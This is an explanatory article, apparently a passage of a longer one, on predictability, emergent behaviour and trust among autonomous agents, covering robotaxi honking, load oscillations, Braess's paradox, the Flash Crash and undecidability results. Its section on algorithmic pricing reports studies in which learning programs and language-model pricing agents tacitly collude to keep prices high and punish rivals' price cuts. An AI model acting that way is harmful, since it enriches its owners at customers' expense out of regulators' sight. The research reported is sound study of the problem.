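# Predictability and trust among autonomous agents without central control

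## What does it mean for agents to have no central control?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that choose their own actions and affect one another by doing so. Driverless taxis on the same streets form one, as do trading programs in the same market. Many of these groups have no central control, meaning that no person or program sees everything that happens and tells each member what to do. Any order comes from how the members interact. This suits settings where a central planner would be too slow or lack authority, but it makes the group's behavior hard to predict or guarantee.

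Engineers have built such systems since at least the 1980s, at first for factories and other industrial work. Newer agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government that consulted firms about how they used these agents, found that deliberately connecting them to each other was still rare. Some agents had nonetheless begun to deal with outsiders. In January 2026, for instance, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases.

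### Agents, and a noisy parking lot

The standard definition of an agent predates language models. *On agent-based software engineering* (Jennings, 2000) defines an agent as a self-contained computer system, situated in some environment, that acts flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. Autonomy here means that the agent controls both its internal state and its behaviour. In a conventional program, a function runs whenever another part of the program calls it. Agents instead request actions from each other, and the recipient decides whether to perform them, as *Applications of Intelligent Agents* (Jennings and Wooldridge) explains.

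Autonomy comes in degrees. A thermostat acts without supervision, but Jennings and Wooldridge reserve the term "intelligent agent" for systems that also take initiative and interact with others. A language-model agent repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the result. Its operators can let this loop run freely or require approval at every step. Words such as "decide" and "negotiate" describe what these programs output and do, without implying that they have an inner life.

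A small case shows what can happen when many agents share a space. In August 2024, residents beside a San Francisco parking lot complained that empty cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, were honking at each other at all hours, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024). Waymo had recently added a safety feature that sounds a car's horn if another car reverses too close to it. This worked well on the street, but it set off chain reactions in a lot full of manoeuvring Waymos, according to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*. A spokesperson quoted in GM Authority's *Many Sleepless Nights for SF Residents as Waymo Robotaxis Keep Honking* (2024) said the company "didn't quite anticipate" how often this would happen in its own lots, and Waymo changed the software.

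The nightly chorus of honking is an example of emergent behaviour, a group pattern that arises from interaction between agents and that nobody programmed into any one of them. Waymo's engineers programmed the honk but not the chain reaction, which needs several cars in a confined space. *Empowered by Wireless Communication* (2010) uses the more familiar example of road traffic, where jams and convoys form as each vehicle responds only to those near it. Emergent behaviour need not be surprising. Anyone who had imagined a full lot of cars following the horn rule could have foreseen the noise, but testing one car, alone or among human drivers, doesn't prompt anyone to imagine that.

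### Three things that can be missing

Central control means that one party can see the whole system and direct what each agent does. Teams of language-model agents sometimes have it. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) distinguishes centralised teams, where a core agent serves as "central planner", from decentralised teams, where agents interact as equals, and hybrid teams, which combine a global plan with local freedom. But "no central control" can also mean that the agents have no common owner, that they have no common designer, or that no one directs events while the system runs. These conditions are easily confused, but they cause different problems.

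Without a common owner, nobody has the authority to correct every agent. Jennings described open networks such as the internet as constantly changing, controlled by no single organisation, and containing software that represents many different interests. Huynh's *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems* similarly describes agents with various owners continuously entering and leaving. An open system, then, is one that agents built and owned by different parties can join and leave. Separate owners may still agree to common rules, so Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all of them, several may sign up to a common framework, or there may be no governing body at all. Systems engineers have a comparable scale for "systems of systems", large systems whose parts are systems in their own right. In IEEE's *Systems Of Systems*,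 the scale runs from "directed" systems under central management to "virtual" ones with no central authority.

The open systems that Jennings and Wooldridge describe have no common designer. Different people build the components at different times with different tools, so nobody knows in advance what the components will be. This can happen even under one owner, when a firm buys its agents from several suppliers. Conversely, firms with nothing else in common may run agents on the same underlying language model. Reid and colleagues list this as a risk in itself, because agents that share a model have correlated blind spots and tend to make the same mistakes, even when they have different owners.

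The third thing that can be missing is anyone directing events at run time, even when the agents have one owner and one designer. Waymo owned every car in the lot and wrote all their software, but it changed the horn rule only after the honking had kept neighbours awake.

Some factories also have a single owner but no central control, in this case by the company's choice. Jennings describes a plant that makes goods to individual order, with parts that must pass through a series of machines. Such plants usually follow a global schedule, typically covering a day, which fixes when each part leaves the store and which machine handles it. Some companies replaced the schedule with agents. Each part has an agent that tries to get it to the end of the line with the right operations done. Each machine has an agent that tries to maximise the machine's throughput and chooses which parts to accept and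 in what order. The part agents negotiate with the machine agents for service, and the agents for parts that will be joined arrange for them to arrive together.

Ownership helps a good deal because an owner can inspect, rewrite or switch off any agent, but it does not by itself ensure that the group behaves as intended. Reid and colleagues conclude that even within a single organisation, some failures arise simply from combining agents into a system. For example, one agent's error can become the next agent's input, or several agents can lead each other to the same false conclusion.

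### Jennings's two drawbacks

Jennings spends most of his 2000 paper arguing that agents are the right way to build complex software, but he also identifies two difficulties specific to the agent-based approach, beyond those of any large, distributed or concurrent program. The first is that the patterns and outcomes of the agents' interactions are inherently unpredictable. The second is that predicting the behaviour of the whole system from its parts is extremely difficult, and sometimes impossible, because emergent behaviour is so likely.

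There are two reasons for the first drawback. One is that agents decide at run time which of their objectives need another agent's help, which agent to ask and when. These decisions depend on the agent's own state at that moment, on what it perceives of its surroundings (which may include the state of other agents) and on the organisational relations in force. To predict the interactions between agents, a designer would have to know all of this for every agent at every moment.

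The other reason is that a request does not determine its result. The recipient may accept it, refuse it, or agree to something different after bargaining, so neither the outcome nor the length of the exchange is clear at the outset. In the factory, suppose a part's agent asks for a slot on a joining machine at ten o'clock and the machine's agent offers half past. This counter-offer also affects agents outside the negotiation. The part due to meet the first one there must rearrange its visit, which may free a place elsewhere for a third part.

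The second drawback concerns the group as a whole. Jennings wrote that when processes run side by side and interact, they produce phenomena that one cannot explain from the behaviour of the individual components alone. More flexible agents leave more room for this emergent behaviour. Jennings did not consider it a defect in every setting, since it may be what makes a simulation of a society or a market accurate. It becomes a drawback where people need predictability. Designers can then reduce it by restricting how agents interact, though this somewhat limits what the agents can do.

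Jennings presents his argument as qualitative, with no theorems or experimental results. It shows that a designer cannot write down the sequence of interactions in advance, because the system deliberately leaves that sequence open, but it does not show that every feature of the outcome is unpredictable. In the same paper, Jennings credits the factory agents with higher throughput and greater robustness to failure, though he gives no figures. The central schedule they replaced had also predicted rather little. Plants rarely kept to it because machines broke down and operations overran, so controllers either rescheduled at great cost or treated an outdated plan as a rough guide.

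### What one might want to predict

Calling a group of agents unpredictable therefore requires saying what about it cannot be predicted. Someone responsible for the group might want to know exactly which agent does what, and when. They might only need a statistic, such as the average load on a machine. Or they might want a guarantee that some particular thing never happens. These differ in difficulty, and succeeding at one does not mean succeeding at the others.

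Suppose the parking lot has 100 cars, and each honks in a given hour with probability 0.1, independently of the rest. Nobody can say which cars will honk or in what order, but the number that honk is much easier to predict. It averages 10, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. For 10,000 cars the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation only 30, so the forecast becomes more precise, relative to the average, as the group grows. But nobody could reasonably promise a silent hour, because even with 100 cars the chance that none of them honks is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000.

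The forecast of the total depends on the cars being independent, and interaction removes that independence. At the opposite extreme, one honk sets off all the others, so in any hour either every car honks or none does. If each car still honks in one hour out of ten, the average number honking per hour is still 1,000 out of 10,000, but the actual number is zero nine-tenths of the time and 10,000 the rest of the time. Careful measurement of a single car would give the right average but would not predict the total for the next hour.

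Guarantees are not always the hardest of the three. If Waymo disconnected every horn in the lot, there would be no honking whatever the cars did, and nobody would need to predict anything else about them. A guarantee is easy to get when a limit on each agent is enough to secure it, but hard when it depends on how the agents' actions combine. Jennings and Wooldridge warned that agents may be the wrong choice where a system must maintain global constraints, respond within a guaranteed time, or avoid deadlock (agents waiting for each other forever), all of which are guarantees about the system as a whole.

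Two further terms depend on this distinction. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within stated limits. The evidence has to match the kind of limit. For example, a year of data on average load is good evidence about average load but weak evidence that the system will never collapse. Controlled emergence is emergent behaviour that designers can keep within chosen limits without directing each agent. Organic Computing, a research initiative that took shape in Germany in the early 2000s, pursued a similar idea, aiming for machines that organise themselves but still allow people to intervene. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, admit that "controlled self-organisation" is a somewhat contradictory goal. They expect such a system to return to a corridor of acceptable performance faster than a conventional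 one after a disturbance, but not to outperform it in general. Because this standard allows the system to leave the corridor temporarily, meeting it does not guarantee that nothing bad ever happens.

### Why agents need trust

An agent that can only make requests of another has to estimate what the other will do, which it would have little need to do if it could give commands. Researchers in this field call that estimate trust. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines trust as an agent's belief that the other party will do what it says it will, or will reciprocate, given an opportunity to defect for a higher payoff. The opportunity to defect matters because, where the rules leave no way to cheat, an agent can rely on them without judging its partner's honesty.

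Trustworthiness is how the other agent will actually behave, and trust is an estimate of it. Reputation is an estimate based on reports from many others. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) draws much the same distinction, treating trust as a subjective belief, trustworthiness as an objective quality and reputation as a collective perception. The three can easily differ. For example, a delivery agent might deliver nine parcels in ten on time. A shop's agent that has used it twice without problems may rate it as nearly perfect. Its reputation may meanwhile be mediocre, even if every report is honest, because most of the reports come from customers with unusually difficult addresses.

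The meaning of "trust" varies. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats trust as a private threshold that an agent sets before it hands over a task, and reputation as a public, verifiable history. It is clearer to separate that threshold from the estimate of how likely the task is to succeed. A 95 per cent chance of safe delivery might be enough for a paperback but not for a passport, because the stakes are higher.

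Ramchurn and colleagues start from the fact that agents in an open system represent different stakeholders, so each is plausibly designed to pursue its own benefit. The agents also differ in ability, and they can leave after a bad deal and return under another name. One response is to design rules of interaction that make honesty the most beneficial strategy, which Ramchurn and colleagues call system-level trust. But these rules involve trade-offs and cannot secure everything at once, and agents can never be fully informed about each other because computing power and communication are limited. Each agent therefore also needs individual-level trust, its own way of judging partners from experience or from what others report, to handle the remaining uncertainty.

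*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that acts for a tenant in a building and must deal with agents from vendors it has never met, running models it cannot inspect. Security checks address whether one of those agents has been compromised, but not whether an uncompromised agent is good at its job. Trust models are meant to assess that.

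The basis for trusting an agent gets weaker as the system becomes more open. Reid and colleagues observe that within one organisation, trust can rest on direct knowledge of where an agent came from, and under a shared framework, a third party can vouch for it. In a fully open setting, little remains except inference from behaviour, which an agent can manipulate. Even a perfect inference covers only one agent in one kind of task, and it may not improve how agents behave together. For example, the Waymos in the parking lot could have made just as much noise even if each had predicted exactly when its neighbour would honk.

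## How do sensible individual decisions produce bad collective results?

Each Waymo in the San Francisco lot followed a rule that made sense for one car. Groups can also go wrong when each agent chooses freely and reasonably. Researchers have studied at least three ways this happens. Agents may act on outdated information, have incentives that conflict with what is best for everyone, or react to each other faster than people can intervene. Real cases often combine these problems, but each problem has a different remedy.

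### Delayed information

Suppose 100 agents share two identical servers, A and B, and each agent wants the less busy one. For some time, 60 agents have been on A and 40 on B. Now, at every step, 10 per cent of the agents on each server reconsider and pick whichever server looks less busy.

If the agents see the current load, six leave A at the first step and about five more at the second, which brings A's average load to 48.6. A is now the less busy server, so 10 per cent of the agents on B move to A, raising its average load to 53.7. After that, A's load alternates between about 47 and 53, a harmless fluctuation.

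If the load figures reach the agents five steps late, the first two steps are the same and the rest are very different.

| Step | Agents on A, current information | Agents on A, information five steps old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 43.7 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 39.4 |
| 5 | 53.5 | 35.4 |
| 6 | 48.2 | 31.9 |
| 7 | 53.4 | 28.7 |
| 8 | 48.0 | 35.8 |

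The load on A drops below 50 at step 2, but agents keep leaving because the figure they see is still 60. Five more rounds of departures shrink the load to 48.6 × 0.9⁵ = 28.7 before the figure from step 2 reaches them and the flow reverses. The agents then overshoot in the other direction, and the load climbs past 50 at step 11 and peaks at about 72 at step 16. This swing between 28 and 72 repeats about every 18 steps and never dies down.

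A delay does more harm when agents respond quickly. If only 2 per cent of them reconsidered at each step, the same five-step delay would produce a swing between roughly 45 and 55. Making each agent quicker to switch to a better option can therefore leave all of them worse off.

In *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008) simulated a more realistic version with 20 consumers and two resources. Each consumer sent a request to the resource it believed to be less busy, waited for the job to finish, paused for a random interval and sent another. They tried two kinds of resource. One worked like a supermarket checkout, where the value to a consumer falls linearly as the queue grows. The other worked like a cinema, where the value falls nonlinearly because good seats go first. Each cinema had 15 places, worth 15, 14, 13 and so on down to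 1.

They also tested a remedy in which each resource rejected new requests at random, with a probability proportional to its current load. A rejected consumer then tried the other resource. The results below are averages over 100 runs, with standard deviations. A short delay is 50 time units and a long one is 100.

| Information | Checkout: time per task (lower is better) | Checkout, with rejection | Cinema: quality of place (higher is better) | Cinema, with rejection |
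| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 160 ± 4 | 160 ± 6 | 9.6 ± 1.5 | 9.7 ± 1.2 |
| Short delay | 160 ± 7 | 160 ± 6 | 9.1 ± 1.9 | 9.8 ± 1.4 |
| Long delay | 167 ± 8 | 161 ± 6 | 7.6 ± 2.1 | 9.6 ± 1.4 |

Delay did much more damage in the cinema than at the checkouts. A checkout with any queue works at full speed, so crowding mostly changes who waits, and average times get longer only when the other checkout runs out of customers. In the cinema, a crowd fills the poor seats in one room while good seats in the next room stay empty.

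Random rejection works because a resource has current information about its own load, even if nobody else does. It turns away more consumers when it is crowded, and they go where there is room. But with a long delay, the cinemas rejected 66 per cent of requests, and the number of completed tasks fell from 331 to 300. The checkouts rejected about a third of requests at every delay, even when information was current and there was no oscillation to prevent.

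Klein and colleagues therefore built a selective version, in which a resource starts rejecting requests only when its recent load shows a regular oscillation. With current information, this cut rejections to zero at the checkouts and 6 per cent in the cinemas. With a long delay, the cinemas still rejected 54 per cent of requests, and average quality was 9.3, slightly below what constant rejection achieved. A resource can avoid mistaking a change in overall demand for an oscillation caused by delay by comparing its load with the other resource's. The two loads rise and fall together when demand is changing, but move in opposite directions when delay is the cause.

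In an open system, the most useful property of this remedy is that the resource's owner can apply it without knowing who built the consumers or having access to their design. *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (2005), by the same three researchers, describes an earlier remedy that doesn't need such access either, which damped the swings by spreading false information about the queues. The later remedy does rely on how consumers respond to rejection. In the 2008 simulations, rejected consumers went to the other resource, and a consumer that kept retrying the crowded one would weaken the effect. Those simulations also had only two resources, leaving larger numbers for later work.

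Work on this problem goes back at least to Tad Hogg and Bernardo Huberman, who modelled programs that choose between shared resources using imperfect and delayed information. The load in their model could oscillate indefinitely or become chaotic, meaning that it never settles into a repeating pattern and that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), they proposed a reward scheme in which successful strategies gain followers at the expense of the others. The scheme turned a population of nearly identical agents into a diverse one, and the chaos gave way to a stable state. They also calculated the minimum diversity that stability requires.

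The two-server model shows why diversity helps. Suppose each agent, when it reconsiders, is equally likely to see the current load or the load from ten steps ago. The information is still five steps old on average, but the load on A settles into a range of about 46 to 54 instead of 28 to 72. Most of the time, the server that is busier now was the less busy one ten steps ago, so half of the agents that reconsider choose A, half choose B, and their moves largely cancel out. Rewards can create this diversity because an agent that moves against the crowd gets the emptier server.

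Diversity among agents can reduce the group's performance. *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems* compares two ways of adding it. If each agent has its own built-in preference between resources, the group settles away from the best division of the load and permanently loses some performance, which the paper proves for an idealised, infinitely large population. If agents instead differ in how much they lose by switching, the group settles where it would have settled anyway. Another option is to smooth the agents' response with a filter. *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments* (Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues, 2004) extends the Hogg–Huberman model from two resources to any number and stabilises it this way.

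All of these methods assume that someone can change the agents or how they are rewarded. Klein and colleagues object that nobody can do this in an open system. Their objection is aimed particularly at a later scheme of Hogg's, which bred agents to look back exactly one oscillation so that the old load they saw resembled the current one. The scheme worked under some conditions, but it required a designer who controlled the whole population.

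### Conflicting incentives

Better information would stop the servers from oscillating, but it would not help in a puzzle that the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. In his puzzle, a new road makes every journey longer even though every driver has full information.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, going through either a town called North or one called South. The road from Start to North is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The road from North to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, wide from Start to South and narrow from South to End. With 2,000 drivers on each route, everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching.

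Now the authorities open a road from North to South that is so short it takes no time to drive. The first driver to use it takes the narrow road to North, crosses to South and takes the other narrow road to End, in 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Others follow, and the narrow roads fill up. Once 2,500 drivers have switched, the shortcut route takes 65 minutes, the same as the original journey. But by then the drivers who haven't switched need 77.5 minutes, because they share a narrow road with the shortcut's users, so they switch too. When all 4,000 use the shortcut, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80. Anyone who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

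The extra 15 minutes arise because drivers have no reason to consider how much they delay others. Each additional car on a narrow road delays every other car there by a hundredth of a minute, which adds up to a total of 40 minutes when 4,000 cars share the road.

A planner who could direct the drivers could leave the new road open. If exactly 500 drivers used it, their trips would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 drivers' trips would take 67.5 minutes. The average would be 64.7 minutes, slightly better than before the road opened. Without someone to limit the number to 500, the road does harm. With 3,000 drivers or fewer in total, nobody would be worse off even if everyone used the road.

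Competing sellers are in a similar trap, but one that benefits their customers. They would all earn more if they kept prices high, yet each can gain by undercutting the others. Sellers who agree to stop undercutting are colluding, and competition law mainly targets such agreements. Pricing programs complicate this because they may learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market. Each of two sellers set its price with Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. Each seller's program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each of 15 possible prices, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous period. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried one at random, and corrected the estimate after each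 result. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market.

To measure the outcome, the researchers used a scale on which 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 1 is the profit the sellers would make if they acted as a single monopolist:

Profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0.8 means that a seller who would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly earns 140. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with 1,000 sessions for each, the average gain ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. It was lower with three or four sellers but still substantial.

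High prices alone don't prove collusion, since programs that have failed to learn might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked at how the programs kept prices up. When one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, making the cut unprofitable, and then both gradually returned to the earlier level. The researchers also removed the conditions that make such punishment work. Programs with no memory of past prices made only modest gains. When programs gave less weight to future profits, the gain fell from over 0.8 to 0.16, of which about 0.12 could be an artefact of allowing only 15 prices. So the programs could learn to compete when competing was the only sensible strategy.

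A more damaging objection is that learning took too long. At a mid-range setting, the programs' behaviour took an average of 850,000 periods to stabilise, which is over 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices daily and about 19 months for one that changes them every minute. Prices started to rise much earlier, though. Critics have also argued that competitors could easily exploit such programs. Calvano and colleagues found little opportunity for this after training, but left open whether it was possible during training.

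Language models don't need the long training because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two pricing agents built on such models into the same type of market and instructed them, in everyday language, to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not suggest cooperating with the competitor, punishing it or avoiding price wars, and the agents did not know that the competitor was a program. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. The result held when the market included random noise, when the agents used different algorithms, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

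Small differences in the wording of the instructions mattered a good deal. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopolist. Agents given the first version also wrote more about the danger of price wars in their reasoning. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers restarted the simulation from an earlier point, with an agent's reasoning replaced by a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

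*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied agents that sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. These agents cooperated in a different way, by dividing the market among themselves.

All of this evidence about strategies comes from simulated markets with few sellers. Fish and colleagues cite research finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but these firms may differ from others in ways that also affect markups. They also note that some airlines and a large Chinese second-hand marketplace have begun using generative AI for pricing, so evidence from real markets may follow.

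Whether the outcome is "bad" also depends on whose interests count. In Braess's puzzle every driver is worse off, but the pricing agents benefit their owners at their customers' expense. An owner who tested an agent for obedience and profit would be satisfied, and a regulator who read its instructions would find no request to collude. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli, who studies populations of AI agents, describes what keeps the prices up as "a regularity, and no one has signed it".

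### Fast mutual reaction

Pricing programs that react to each other can also raise prices to levels that benefit nobody. Baronchelli recounts how, in 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs that tracked each other's price for an out-of-print biology text, *The Making of a Fly*. The listed price reached $23,698,655.93.

Even simple pricing rules can combine to produce a bad result. Suppose one program always charges 99 per cent of its rival's price and the other always charges 125 per cent. Either rule might make sense against a rival with a steady price. Together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375 in every round, so a $40 book passes $23 million after a little over 60 rounds. The owners have about two months to notice if a round takes a day, but only about a minute if it takes a second.

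Nobody needs to buy a $23 million book, but in financial markets, programs trade on such prices. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the Flash Crash. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in a joint report, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduced an edited summary.

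Traders were already nervous that day because of the European debt crisis, and there were fewer buy orders than usual. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This is a reasonable way to avoid flooding a market if high volume means there are many willing buyers.

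High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 they began selling to reduce their holdings. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the next few minutes, and the fund's program responded to this extra volume by selling faster. The E-Mini fell about 3 per cent in four minutes.

With too few outside buyers, the high-frequency traders then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. Over 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Under its 9 per cent rule, the program could respond to that volume by selling over 2,400 more contracts. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds, and the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market shrank to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

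At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The pause let some selling pressure ease and buyers return, and prices soon began to recover. Like the random rejection of requests, the pause changed how agents interacted and did not require knowing how any trader's program worked.

A second crisis hit individual shares, partly because many firms had set their systems to stop trading after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. This is prudent for one firm, and the regulators noted that a single withdrawal might make little difference to the market. But many firms withdrew at about the same time. Some sell orders then met only placeholder bids, which market-making firms post far from the real price to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price. Shares changed hands for as little as a penny and as much as $100,000. The exchanges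 later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before.

How much blame the fund's program deserves is disputed. The same company had once sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, whereas this sale took 20 minutes. But the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause, while all sellers of its type together had sold more than 80,000 net. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, also reports that the data firm Nanex argued the program never sent orders that would execute immediately, while other researchers found that about half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately.

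Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-Mini trade to compare 6 May with the three days before it. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders on the day of the crash, and these accounts made up 29 per cent of trading volume. Their buying and selling had the same relationship to price changes during the crash as on the three earlier days. Slower intermediaries did change their behaviour, but even a perfect record of how the high-frequency traders normally traded would have contained no sign of the crash.

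## Can collective behaviour be calculated in advance?

Anyone who knows each agent's rule and starting point can work out what a group will do by simulating it step by step, as with the 100 agents that swung between two servers. But this gives the answer for only one starting point and a limited number of steps. Designers would like a method that covers every starting point for all time, preferably one they can use before they build anything. Mathematicians have proved that no general method exists for several versions of this problem, though one may still exist for a particular system.

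### What "undecidable" means

A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop when run on a given input. Running the program may not help, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable. If a program, Predictor, always answered correctly, someone could use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary would read the text of any program and get Predictor's answer on whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. It would then do the opposite, running for ever if the answer was "stops" and stopping if the answer was "runs for ever". If Contrary were given its own text, Predictor's answer about it would be wrong either way, so Predictor cannot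 exist.

Many individual cases are still easy. For example, a program that only prints one word obviously stops. The proof also relies on unlimited memory. A machine with a finite number of states and no outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself for ever. Every undecidability proof therefore needs something unlimited, such as memory, the number of agents or the precision of a quantity. How much such a proof matters for a real system depends on whether the system has that unlimited feature, or comes close enough that the limit makes no practical difference.

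### Writing and checking programs

Edmonds and Bryson, in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* (2004), used the halting problem to argue that nobody can build complex multi-agent systems by formal design alone. A formal specification states in logic or mathematics what a program must do. They showed that no general method can produce a correct program for every specification that a program could meet, and that none can check whether any given program meets any given specification.

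The argument for both uses a limited halting problem. For some number n, the specification requires a program that correctly answers whether each of the first n programs halts on each of the first n inputs. An n × n table of ones and zeros is enough to store the answers, and the correct table certainly exists. But a method that produced this table for every n would solve Turing's general halting problem. For example, one could find out whether program 70 halts on input 12 by generating the table for n = 70 and looking up the entry.

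A universal checker would be just as powerful. There are finitely many tables of a given size (512 for n = 3), so we could use the checker to test each table against the specification until it found one that passed, then read the answer from that table. Both results require a specification language that can express basic arithmetic, which almost all realistic applications need.

Edmonds and Bryson described agents that only pass tokens, to show how simple an affected multi-agent system can be. Each agent has a fixed list of numbered plans and a store of tokens that grows by one at every step. To carry out a plan, the agent gives single tokens to particular agents, then tests whether a given agent's store is empty. The result determines which plan it follows next.

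These agents can carry out any computation that a computer can. They do this by running a basic kind of program that only raises counters, lowers them and jumps to another line when a counter reaches zero. One agent represents each counter. An agent raises its counter by keeping its new token, leaves it unchanged by giving that token to a spare agent that serves as a bin, and lowers it by giving away two tokens. All the agents test the same store, so they all move to the same plan number. Their seventh plans, for example, together carry out line seven of the program.

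Since the agents can imitate any program, nobody has a general method for predicting what such a system will do. Edmonds and Bryson apply this to any way of dividing these systems into two groups. That is too broad, because some divisions are easy to check, such as whether a system has more than five agents. Rice's theorem, which they cite, covers what a program computes but not the visible features of its design.

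### Does having many agents make it harder?

The two general results are about single programs and do not depend on interaction between agents. The token-passing example does involve several agents, but four suffice, because two counters are enough to make halting undecidable and the construction adds two auxiliary agents. A single program with two counters is equally hard to predict. Both have unlimited storage, and if every store were limited to a million tokens, halting would be decidable. Interaction still matters in one respect. Halting is decidable for a machine with one counter, so agents that are easy to analyse individually can form a group that is hard to analyse.

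Better evidence that having multiple agents creates a distinct difficulty comes from work with linear temporal logic, a less expressive specification language. It can express requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer" but not general arithmetic. Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recount the history in *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*. Since 1969, there has been a general method for a single process that either constructs a program meeting the specification or establishes that none exists. In 1990, Pnueli and Rosner proved that no such method exists for two processes that receive different inputs and cannot communicate.

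The problem can remain undecidable even when agents communicate constantly. Bollig and colleagues proved this for two processes that send each other everything they know in every round, over links that can lose one of the two messages but never both. A sender cannot be sure that its latest message arrived, and each round has three possible outcomes, so there are 3ʳ possible delivery histories after r rounds. The proof uses this growing uncertainty as unlimited memory.

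The researchers also found that, for any pattern of message loss that a finite automaton can describe, a method exists exactly when the two processes can repeatedly agree on a common choice within a fixed number of rounds. They verified this result with the proof-checking program Lean. So having several agents makes design harder because of what each agent doesn't know about the others, and this difficulty can arise with only two agents.

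### A learning rule that can imitate any computer

Many agents adjust their behaviour as they go, as the pricing programs did. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, studied one of the simplest settings for this, a matrix game. Two players each choose from a list of actions, and a table gives the payoff for every combination. Each player mixes its actions in certain proportions and changes them by a rule called replicator dynamics:

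Growth of an action's share = current share × (that action's payoff − the player's average payoff)

A player uses an action more often over time when it earns more than the average, and less often when it earns less. For example, if a player uses an action 20 per cent of the time, and it earns 3 while the average is 2, that share grows at a rate of 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2 per unit of time.

Andrade and colleagues proved that this rule can simulate any computer program in some matrix games. They started from equations that other mathematicians had constructed in fluid dynamics, which describe a point moving on a 17-dimensional sphere. The starting position encodes a program and its input, and the point enters a particular region if and only if the program halts with a particular output. Andrade and colleagues extended these equations to the surrounding space and shifted them so that all quantities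 stayed positive. They then used an earlier theorem to translate the motion exactly into replicator dynamics on a suitable payoff table. As a result, no general procedure can determine whether play will ever reach a given region.

Individual players can still have a good guarantee about their own payoffs. Replicator dynamics is a "no-regret" rule, meaning that a player's average payoff over time ends up at least roughly as high as the best single action would have earned. Someone could verify that guarantee for both players and still have no general way to work out where their play will lead.

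The proof needs exact proportions and continuous time, whereas software works with rounded numbers in separate steps. For the step-by-step version of the rule, Andrade and colleagues could imitate programs only for a bounded number of steps, because errors accumulate, and they left the general case open. Their upper bound on the number of actions is about 10¹⁷, although they expect that far fewer would be enough. They also present convergence to an equilibrium as undecidable because it is a special case of reaching a region, but special cases of an undecidable problem can be decidable.

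### How often does learning become chaotic?

We can learn little about ordinary games from a specially constructed one. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) instead generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player. The players kept a score for every move. In each round, the old scores shrank by a fraction α, and each move gained the payoff it would have earned against the opponent's current mix of moves. Players then used higher-scoring moves more often. Once the payoffs were fixed, the process was deterministic.

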